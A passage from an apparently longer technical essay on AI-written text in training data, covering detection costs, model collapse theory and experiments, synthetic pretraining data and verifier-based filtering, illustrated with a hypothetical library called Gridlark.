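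Accurate detection is expensive, too. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all 67 AI-built sites that Binoculars had missed, but He and colleagues calculate that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to check, which would cost over $100 million at the same price per page. A large developer could probably negotiate a lower price or train its own detector.

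No one appears to have published a measurement of how much AI text is left in a finished training set. Researchers could estimate this for open sets such as FineWeb by running the same detector on a sample of pages before and after each filter. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models, whose developers keep their training data private.

### Choosing sources and dates

Developers can avoid much AI text without judging every page, because they decide how much to take from each source. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, tested several mixtures of English web text and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. The aim was better test results, but a developer could use the same method to limit AI text. If half of a training set came from a crawl in which 24% of the text was AI-written, and the other half came from books and archives with no AI text, 12% of the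 whole set would be AI-written. These shares have to be measured in words rather than pages, because long pages contribute more to training.

A date limit is the surest way to exclude AI text. A page in a 2021 snapshot must have existed in 2021, whatever date it displays. Filtering a newer snapshot by date is less reliable because few pages carry a publication date. The age of a site is also a poor guide. Of the AI-written sites that He and colleagues found through Bing, 67.6% had at least one archived page from before 2023. One was an unused address in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries.

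A training set that ends in 2021 contains nothing about Gridlark 2. A model developer could combine older snapshots, for general knowledge, with recent text from selected sources, such as official documentation, release notes and source code. This would keep out most AI-written blogs, but it would also exclude a user's post on a little-known site explaining why Gridlark misreads dates. Gridlark's makers may also have used AI to write the official pages.

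For those recent pages, checking the facts is more useful than finding out whether a person or a model wrote them. A program can install the package that a tutorial names and run the tutorial's examples. Checking only that the package exists is not enough, because `react-codeshift` has existed as an empty package since Eriksen registered the name.

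## Model collapse: the theory and the experiments

Some AI text gets past the filters and into training sets, so later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. The theory of how this can damage the later models starts with a case simple enough to work out by hand.

### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose the data are single numbers that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The variance measures how widely the numbers spread. The model is also a bell curve. A developer fits it to *n* of the numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. For a normal distribution, these are

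m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)².

The sampled numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean, *m*, than to the true mean, μ. Their average squared distance from μ is σ² in expectation. Of this, σ²/n comes from the gap between *m* and μ, which *v* leaves out. The expected value of *v* is therefore

E[v] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

The developer now discards the original numbers, draws *n* new ones from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after *t* rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the expected variance remains if each round uses 100 numbers (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and about 99% remains if each uses 10,000.

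The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. After 100 rounds with 100 numbers each, the centre is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from where it began.

The 37% is an average over many runs, raised by a few that keep much more of the variance. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains.

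Dividing by n − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays at σ² in every generation. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random rises and falls multiply, so they don't cancel out. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original.

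These results depend on how much data each round uses. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) proves that in simple cases like this one, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data. For example, if the sample started at 100 numbers and doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall below about 98% of its original value.

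### Why rare cases vanish first

As the curve narrows, numbers far from the mean become rare much faster than numbers closer to it. At the start, about 32% of the numbers lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and about 1 in 370 lie more than three away. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, about 10% still lie more than one original standard deviation away, but only about 1 in 1.4 million lie more than three original standard deviations away.

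The same thing happens with separate items, such as the options of a programming library. Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 programs that use Gridlark, and each new generation consists of 10,000 programs drawn at random from the previous one. This assumes the model makes no errors, so an option can disappear only by chance.

| Share of the original programs that use the option | Expected number in the first sample | Chance it is gone after 1 round | Chance it is gone after 10 rounds |
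| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% |

Shumailov and colleagues point out that because a lost option can't return, only one option is left if the process goes on long enough. Each option's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so an option used in 1 of 10,000 programs has a 99.99% chance of eventually disappearing.

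Reaching that final state takes a very long time. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues note that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. Taking this simple model at face value, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare cases can disappear much sooner. In the Gridlark example, the rarest options are mostly gone after ten rounds, while total collapse would take thousands.

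The common functions of a popular library are therefore at little risk. Little-used options, obscure libraries and fixes for unusual software conflicts are at much greater risk, and so is any new tool while few people have written about it. A model could also become bad at using such a tool long before the last example disappears, since Kandpal and colleagues found that models do poorly on questions about rarely mentioned facts.

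Real models add errors to the losses caused by chance. Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of these errors. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when a developer fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data. Either kind of error can grow as each model trains on the previous one's output.

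### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse in a language model called OPT-125m, which Meta released and which has 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured its perplexity on text from the same collection that it had not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 34 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on wikitext2 and 34 afterwards.

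The researchers then ran the following loop:

1. They divided the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64.
2. They collected the continuations into an artificial training set of the same size as the original.
3. They trained the next model on the artificial set and repeated the process, up to a ninth generation.

They ran the experiment five times. When they kept none of the original text, the later models' perplexity on real text was 20 to 28 points worse. In a second version, they kept a random 10% of the original text at each generation, and performance fell only slightly. But they also trained each of these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

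The later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But they also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, for example, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

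The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were causing the damage, so they tried penalising repetition. This made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This probably sped up the loss of variety, because unusual wording had little chance of entering even the first artificial training set. The model was also tiny by current standards, and in the main version of the experiment each generation learned only from the previous one's output.

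### Replacing the data or keeping it

Old web pages stay online when a company releases a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of training successive models on earlier models' output. In the first, each model's output replaced the earlier data. In the second, it was added to the original data and the output of all previous models.

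They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression. Each of *T* original examples has *d* input numbers and one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples. It then generates a new output for each set of inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from the result. An earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that, if each round's data replace the last, the expected error of the *n*th model is

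E(replace) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate, the error is

E(accumulate) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The noise from round *i* affects only 1/*i* of the data at that point, so its effect on the estimated weights shrinks by a factor of *i*. Because the error is a squared quantity, the noise's contribution to it shrinks by a factor of *i*².

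An accumulating data set also gets larger, which could itself be an advantage. To check this, the researchers considered a third case, in which each model learns only from the previous model's output but gets as many examples as in the accumulating case. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing data | Accumulate |
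| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By the tenth generation, the original examples make up only 10% of the accumulated data, yet the error is 55% above its starting level rather than ten times as high. More synthetic data slows the error's growth but doesn't stop it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the limit of π²/6 to a large family of other statistical models.

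Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set as large as the original. The table gives their reported losses as perplexity.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Tenth, replacing |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
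| The same, with less random sampling | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

With accumulated data, the later models were slightly better than the first. This may be because they trained for more steps, since their data sets were larger. But the larger size doesn't explain why they avoided collapse, because the small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 8.8 in the fourth generation when it trained on an equally large set that was entirely synthetic.

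The second row also suggests why Shumailov and colleagues got such bad results. A chain that discards its old data collapses much faster when sampling strongly favours likely words.

The TinyStories test is limited as evidence about human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The stories' simple language probably contained fewer rare cases than programmers' posts do. The test also measured average performance, which can stay good while a few rare items disappear.

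A test on pictures of faces gives some reason to worry that rare details will disappear. When data accumulated, the error rose slowly instead of staying level, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a picture of someone wearing them. A language model might likewise handle Gridlark's option for password-protected files when a user mentions it, but rarely suggest it.

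### A fixed training budget

Accumulating data makes each generation of models more expensive to train. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the tenth model would learn from ten times as much data as the first. Developers have enlarged their training sets, as Meta did from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, but they can't match the web's growth indefinitely.

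*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) includes a setting in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance worsened slowly, without the explosive decline that occurs when data are replaced. Schaeffer and colleagues had described the error in this setting as apparently stabilising, and noted that nobody had yet proved that it would.

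Old text protects rare cases less well when the training budget is fixed. Suppose the original archive has 1,000 pages, five of which explain Gridlark's password option, and nine models have each added 1,000 pages. A random sample of 1,000 pages would contain an average of only 0.5 original pages about the option. The next model would have to learn it mainly from pages written by earlier models, if any of those covered it. A developer can avoid this by taking more old pages than a random sample would include.

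### When a small share stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, dispute that keeping real data is enough. They also study linear regression, but they ask what happens to a single model as its training set grows and a fixed share of that set remains synthetic. For a large training set, the error is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

*n* is now the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples is from the true one. Adding data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below *p*²*c*² unless the developer removes almost all of the synthetic data or improves its quality.

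Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, and each example has 100 inputs. A million real examples reduce the error to about 0.0001, and 100 million reduce it to 0.000001. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the error stays above 0.0001 however many the developer collects, so the developer loses nearly all the benefit of the extra 99 million. If 10% are synthetic, the error stays above 0.01, a level that 10,000 real examples alone would have reached.

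Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong model collapse", and it is the basis of their claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. The 1% stops further improvement in this model, but it doesn't make a good model bad.

The result depends on the following assumptions:

- The synthetic share stays fixed as the training set grows.
- The synthetic examples all follow the same wrong rule, so their errors don't average out.
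- The quality of the synthetic data doesn't improve.
- The developer doesn't correct or select the synthetic examples.

The quality assumption largely explains why this result seems to contradict that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In their loop, a larger original data set gives a better first model, which generates better synthetic data. The error under accumulation is at most 1.64 times that of the first model, so it still falls towards zero as *T* grows. Their paper increases the number of generations, while the other increases the amount of data and keeps its flaws the same.

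AI-written programming tutorials could plausibly have flaws that persist however many tutorials are added. If thousands of them still use `load_sheet`, more like them won't correct the mistake. But Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the true distribution as synthetic, whoever produced them. A tutorial that a person wrote before Gridlark 2 would therefore do the same damage, while a correct AI-written tutorial would do none.

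The researchers also tested language models, using more than two million short stories written by an AI model called Mixtral. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on these stories and had it write synthetic versions. They then trained other models on mixtures of the Mixtral and GPT-2 stories. Even moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement that came from more training text. The researchers expect improvement to stop eventually, but the language experiment showed only the slowdown.

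Making a model larger doesn't necessarily help. In a test of models trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better at first. Once the training set passed about 30 billion tokens, smaller models did better, apparently because the larger ones learned the stories' flaws more closely.

Dohmatob and colleagues considered two ways for developers to limit the damage. One is to give synthetic examples less weight in training, but in their model the best weight approaches zero as the amount of real data grows. The other is to mix fresh real data into every generation. In theory, this restores the benefit of larger training sets, but developers need plenty of real data and must be able to tell it apart from synthetic data. In the researchers' test, training on the mixture still gave worse results than training on its real data alone.

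### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

- **Average error:** it rises disastrously, it rises at all, or it grows without limit over the generations.
- **The range of output:** variety shrinks towards nothing, whole types of data disappear or blur together, rare data disappear, or invented data appear.
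- **The value of more data:** a larger training set helps less than it would have if all the data were real.

These definitions explain a disagreement over an earlier study by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which the error of a face-generating model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising.

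The next table applies three of the definitions to the main results.

| Setting | Does the error rise? | Does it grow without limit? | Do rare cases disappear? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| OPT-125m, no original text kept | Yes | Apparently not | Disputed |
| Regression, data replaced | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Regression, data accumulated | Yes, by up to 64% | No | Not tested |
| Story models, data accumulated | No | No sign of it | Not tested |
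| Face model, data accumulated | Yes, slowly | Unclear | Some details do |
| Regression, fixed synthetic share | Yes | No, but improvement stops | Not tested |

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the first row. They examined an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, in which the error rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. They argue that this was collapse only in the sense that invented text appeared. Shumailov and colleagues regard the shift towards likely text as a sign that rare text was disappearing.

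Few of the results in the table conflict. Regression error grows when each generation's data replaces the last and stays limited when data accumulates, because the models train on different data. Accumulation can also keep error limited even while a fixed share of flawed data stops further progress. The disagreement is about which of these settings describes how future models will be trained.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a disastrous or unlimited rise in average error is unlikely when real and synthetic data accumulate. They expect models to lose some rare data, but nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also found no research connecting this loss to how data accumulate, which is the most important gap in the evidence about little-used tools.

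### Experiments and reviews from 2026

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined which parts of language disappear first. They ran ten generations with two models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model, so any damage could pass between generations only through the text.

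Rarer forms disappeared before common ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped testing after three generations might have concluded that the loop was improving the text.

Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70% of the passages each time. Keeping a random 70% did not prevent the later decline, but the score held up when another model selected the passages that worked best in tests of question answering, consistency and summarising.

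In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained models on programs the models had written. They mainly used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion weights, and checked their results on three other families of coding models. In each round, they trained on 5,000 generated programs, either unreviewed or selected by one of several kinds of filter.

Every version scored worse on programming tests than it had at the start. Checks such as compiling the code kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the programs increasingly failed to do what the tasks required. When a model judged its own code, it approved more of its programs over time even as fewer of them were correct. These loops included no fresh human code, so they resemble the replacement experiments more than ordinary pretraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*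 reports that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, summarise the field more pessimistically than Schaeffer and colleagues do. They write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. The first claim comes from *Strong Model Collapse*, where "collapse" means that improvement stops. The second is about a chain of models, and a developer who has kept the old text can still train a new model on it.

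Their review also lists warning signs that a developer could monitor: common words become more probable, the number of different phrases falls, and performance on rare subjects drops early. A useful test for programming models would include rarely used functions and options, because an overall score could hide worse performance on them.

### The setting closest to the web

The web resembles accumulation much more than replacement. Old human pages remain in archives, people still write new ones, and developers choose how much of each source to use. The experimental version with a fixed training budget is probably the closest match tested so far, though it leaves out new human writing and deliberate selection.

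Accumulation protects rare cases less than the limit of π²/6 might suggest. The regression result concerns random errors, which partly cancel out, unlike a consistent preference for common cases. Suppose each model mentions Gridlark's password option 90% as often as its training data do. The table shows how often later models would mention it, as a percentage of its frequency in the original human text.

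| Model | Replace | Accumulate, no new human text | Half of every training set is human text |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10th | 35% | 74% | 82% |
| 100th | 0.003% | 59% | 82% |

In the last column, the human-written half of the training text always mentions the option at its original rate. If models wrote only a quarter of the training text, roughly the AI share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages, the figure would settle at 87%. Keeping old text greatly slows the decline, and a steady supply of human text stops it before the figure reaches zero.

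The 90% figure is invented, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Developers can push it above 100% by asking models to write about rare cases, as PriCoder does.

No archive of old human text covers Gridlark 2, so the original data has to come from its manual, release notes, source code and any early user posts. If a developer includes these in every training set, later AI-written tutorials accumulate alongside an accurate source. But if the developer trains only on the tutorials, each model learns about Gridlark from the previous model's output, and the replacement experiments are the better guide to what will happen.

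## Synthetic data in large training runs

Model collapse experiments mostly test what happens when models keep learning from whatever earlier models wrote. Developers also add AI-written text to their training data on purpose, choosing what it is based on, how a model should write it and how much human writing to mix with it. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main training set were synthetic.

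### Rewritten pages and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. The models had up to 3 billion weights and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A model with 7 billion weights wrote three kinds of synthetic text:

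- web pages rewritten in clear, well-organised English;
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers;
- new textbook chapters, for which web pages supplied only keywords and outlines.

Microsoft's phi models had pioneered the textbook approach a few years earlier.

The researchers measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, on 15 collections of English text without code or mathematics. For a model of fixed size, they described how the loss falls with more training text by the curve

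L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, and B, β and E are fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain however much text the developer added. A curve fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
| :--- | :--- |
| Rewritten pages only | No clear improvement |
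| One third rewritten pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner in larger runs |
| Two thirds rewritten pages | Similar to one third |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of clearly rewritten pages was about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

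Rewriting a page can make it clearer while keeping most of its facts, but it also loses some of the web's variety. Kang and colleagues found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary, and that models did badly on words that were common in the tests but rare in training. Mixing in ordinary pages restores some of the missing words. That can't fully explain why the mixture gave better results, because web pages alone matched the tests' vocabulary best and still did worse.

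The textbook chapters had no source page to supply their facts, so their content depended more on what the model tended to write about a keyword. Kang and colleagues regard the chapters' higher loss as consistent with model collapse, but the results only partly resemble it. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts that a fixed share of flawed text does relatively more harm as the training set grows, whereas the mixture with one third textbooks overtook web pages as the training set grew. The estimated value of E was also lower for every mixture than for web pages alone. The one-third mixture's advantage did seem to shrink in larger models, which fits the theory better.

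The speed-up might be smaller if measured against a well-filtered collection, since rewriting could have repaired pages that a developer would normally discard. The study also covered only one round of training.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used better web pages, which a classifier had rated highly for educational value. A model with 1 billion weights rewrote these pages in formats that included tutorials. The researchers then trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on the best collection of ordinary web text averaged 13.77.

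| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |

Machine-written tutorials were useful alongside ordinary writing but a poor replacement for it. Models trained on the structured formats did worse on tests of everyday common sense, and adding web pages to the training data restored part of that ability. The tutorials covered general subjects, so the result may not apply to software.

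In this study, the best synthetic share was between 60% and 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tests, because exercises and question lists resemble benchmark questions more than they resemble ordinary prose. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking text that matches the format of a benchmark for better training text.

The best mixture can also change with the size of the model. *K2-Horizon* compares a mixture rich in web text with one rich in instructions and answers. At 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture scored higher, 40.5 to 36.6. For a model with 31 billion weights, the web-heavy mixture was predicted to score higher, 57.4 to 55.1, and the developers based their training data on it. They did not train a full-size model on the instruction-heavy mixture, so the predicted reversal is untested.

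Rewriting may be most valuable when human text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained small models on only a tenth of the human text usually recommended for their size. Synthetic text based on that material substituted for 5.2 times as much unique human text as repeating the originals did.

### What recent models train on

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) distinguishes semi-synthetic text, such as altered web pages and new solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic text, in which a model writes both the task and the solution. Much of the synthetic text in recent training sets is semi-synthetic. In Nemotron-CC, a large open dataset built from Common Crawl, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic, according to NVIDIA, which released it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than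 8 trillion synthetic tokens prepared for a 20-trillion-token mixture. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, and about 800 billion were code.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), five categories of filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the first phase of training and 38% of the second. Some of the other training text, such as sample instructions with answers, is synthetic too.

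The web pages that models rewrite into training data may already contain AI writing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a model to rewrite high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2025, into 2.1 trillion new tokens. Some of the text the model rewrote from the later snapshots was probably written by other models.

Programming text often involves more invention. For *K2-Horizon*, a model wrote 259 million programming tasks. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, and random choices of difficulty, style and subject. Even tasks about the same algorithm had little wording in common. However, 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!", which the developers removed.

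Some developers already train models on machine-written lessons about code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists educational explanations among the synthetic parts of a 10.6-trillion-token training set, along with code reviews, rewritten programs, and questions and answers. It concludes that synthetic code data can be a useful supplement to real code, particularly for smaller models.

Variety in synthetic data seems to matter more than consistent structure. Niklaus and colleagues compared two small models that rewrote pages as mathematics problems. Qwen 3 included a problem and a solution every time, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text learned more. In 1,000 outputs, 115 of Qwen's started with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

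Using a larger model to write synthetic data doesn't necessarily improve the data. Kang and colleagues got no better results from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of its data. Both findings concern rewriting existing pages, which is easier than explaining an unfamiliar library correctly.

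Developers also reuse one another's synthetic text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from NVIDIA's public datasets, which contain both natural and synthetic text. If a rewriting model described Gridlark incorrectly in those datasets, several companies' models could learn the same mistake.

Source material matters especially when a model trains only on synthetic text. The dataset in *It's All Training* (2026) was generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One model trained on it declined to answer questions about 67% of the people, places and other entities outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but it doesn't help someone trying to use a tool the articles don't cover.

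### Generate, test, keep and retrain

Developers differ on how much synthetic text they check. Most of the synthetic text in *K2-Horizon* was unverified, and its developers did not run the generated programs. They argue that discarding a solution with a wrong answer would waste thousands of useful tokens and reduce variety. In a document containing the error 2 + 2 = 5, for example, only one token is wrong.

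That argument is stronger for scattered errors than for repeated ones. If the model writing the lessons wrongly uses `load_sheet` in every lesson on Gridlark 2, only a few tokens are wrong, but they are the most important ones for the next model to learn correctly.

Other developers check every document. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2.83 trillion tokens of text translated from English into Indian languages. For the twelve main languages, a model compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. The developers kept translations that scored at least 75, had the model rewrite and recheck the others, and dropped any that still failed. They acknowledge that the same model wrote and judged the translations, so it may have scored its own work too highly.

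With code, a developer can rely on running the program. For example, *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes testing synthetic solutions against the examples in their own documentation. For Gridlark 2, the full cycle might look like this:

1. **Generate.** A model writes 1,000 programs for tasks with known totals. Of these, 300 are correct.
2. **Test.** The computer runs each program and compares its total with the right one. All the correct programs pass, and so do 35 of the 700 faulty ones, because the test files contain no hidden rows.
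3. **Keep what passes.** The developer keeps 335 programs. About 10% of them are faulty, compared with 70% before the test.
4. **Retrain.** A model trains on these programs, usually along with other text, and the cycle can begin again.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes software for building such processes. A developer can combine fixed rules, outside checking services and models that act as judges. For a database query, one stage can check whether it is valid and another can have a model score it. The software records which checks a rejected item failed, so the developer can find out whether the item or the test was at fault.

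The 35 faulty programs are likely to cause lasting trouble because the test can't detect their mistakes. A model trained on them may make the same mistakes more often, and the next round's test will miss them again.

### The limits of the verifier's knowledge

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses this problem in linear regression, where a model estimates the rule that links inputs to an output. The verifier has its own estimate of the rule, written θ_c, which may be slightly wrong. It accepts an example with inputs *x* and output *y* if

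|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The left-hand side is the gap between the example and the verifier's prediction. On the right, *r* controls how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier outputs only yes or no.

Filtering reduces random error in the next model, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The first effect can win at the start, if the verifier is reasonably accurate and accepts enough examples. Over many rounds, with ever more accepted examples, the model converges to θ_c, even if θ_c is wrong. Leaving out random error,

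‖θₖ − θ_c‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖,

where θₖ is the model's estimate after *k* rounds and ρ is a number below 1.

Suppose the correct value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. The table shows how far the model is from the correct value.

| First estimate | Error at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
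| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 9.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The first model improves until it is as accurate as the verifier. The second improves and then loses some of its gains. The third starts out better than the verifier, so the process eventually makes it worse. A stricter verifier speeds up these changes but doesn't affect the final result.

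The researchers found a similar pattern with pictures of handwritten digits. A model first learned from 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own images, with a verifier keeping the most realistic 10% each time. When the verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. Its final error was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed, and without a verifier the images became much worse.

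The good verifier had been trained on far more real images than the model, so it supplied information the model lacked. It also rejected hard-to-draw digits more often than others, which can also make rare cases disappear. In a test with news summaries, the verifier compared the model's summaries with existing reference summaries. Both loops therefore depended on outside material to succeed.

The installed Gridlark library can supply that outside information and correct a widespread mistake about `open_sheet`. The developer still has to choose the tests, and the model may learn only enough to pass them. Linear regression is also much simpler than software, where different programs can all be correct.

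Repeated training on synthetic data can improve some of a model's skills while damaging others. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model improved at some skills it already had, such as handling data and money, but got worse at weaker ones, including algebra and scheduling.

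Their remedy uses a model's pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills it lacks. The model then writes problems that require those skills. The system selects problems to which the model gives several plausible answers, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. A stronger outside model checks the solutions. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the data verified so far.

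The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training data | Qwen 3, 1.7B | Qwen 3, 4B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| No further training | 59.54 | 71.10 |
| Human data | 60.70 | 71.92 |
| Ordinary self-written problems | 60.04 | 71.45 |
| Problems aimed at weak skills | 61.52 | 72.86 |

The gains are small, but the targeted problems did slightly better than human data. Much of the reliable information probably came from the outside model that checked the answers. A developer could also aim these problems at rare cases, such as Gridlark's password option.

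### Why code is easier to check than advice

A computer can run a program and compare its result with the expected one as often as necessary, with little compute. How convincing the explanation sounds doesn't affect the outcome. Most tutorials combine code with claims that are harder to test.

| Part of a lesson on Gridlark | How to check it | What the check could miss |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A program that opens a file with `open_sheet` | Run it with version 2 | Failures with other files |
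| A total for the year's sales | Compare it with a known total | Errors the test file doesn't trigger |
| "`open_sheet` skips hidden rows" | Try a file with hidden rows | Exceptions to the rule |
| "Remove duplicates after joining the files" | Try both orders on several files | Users whose files need the other order |
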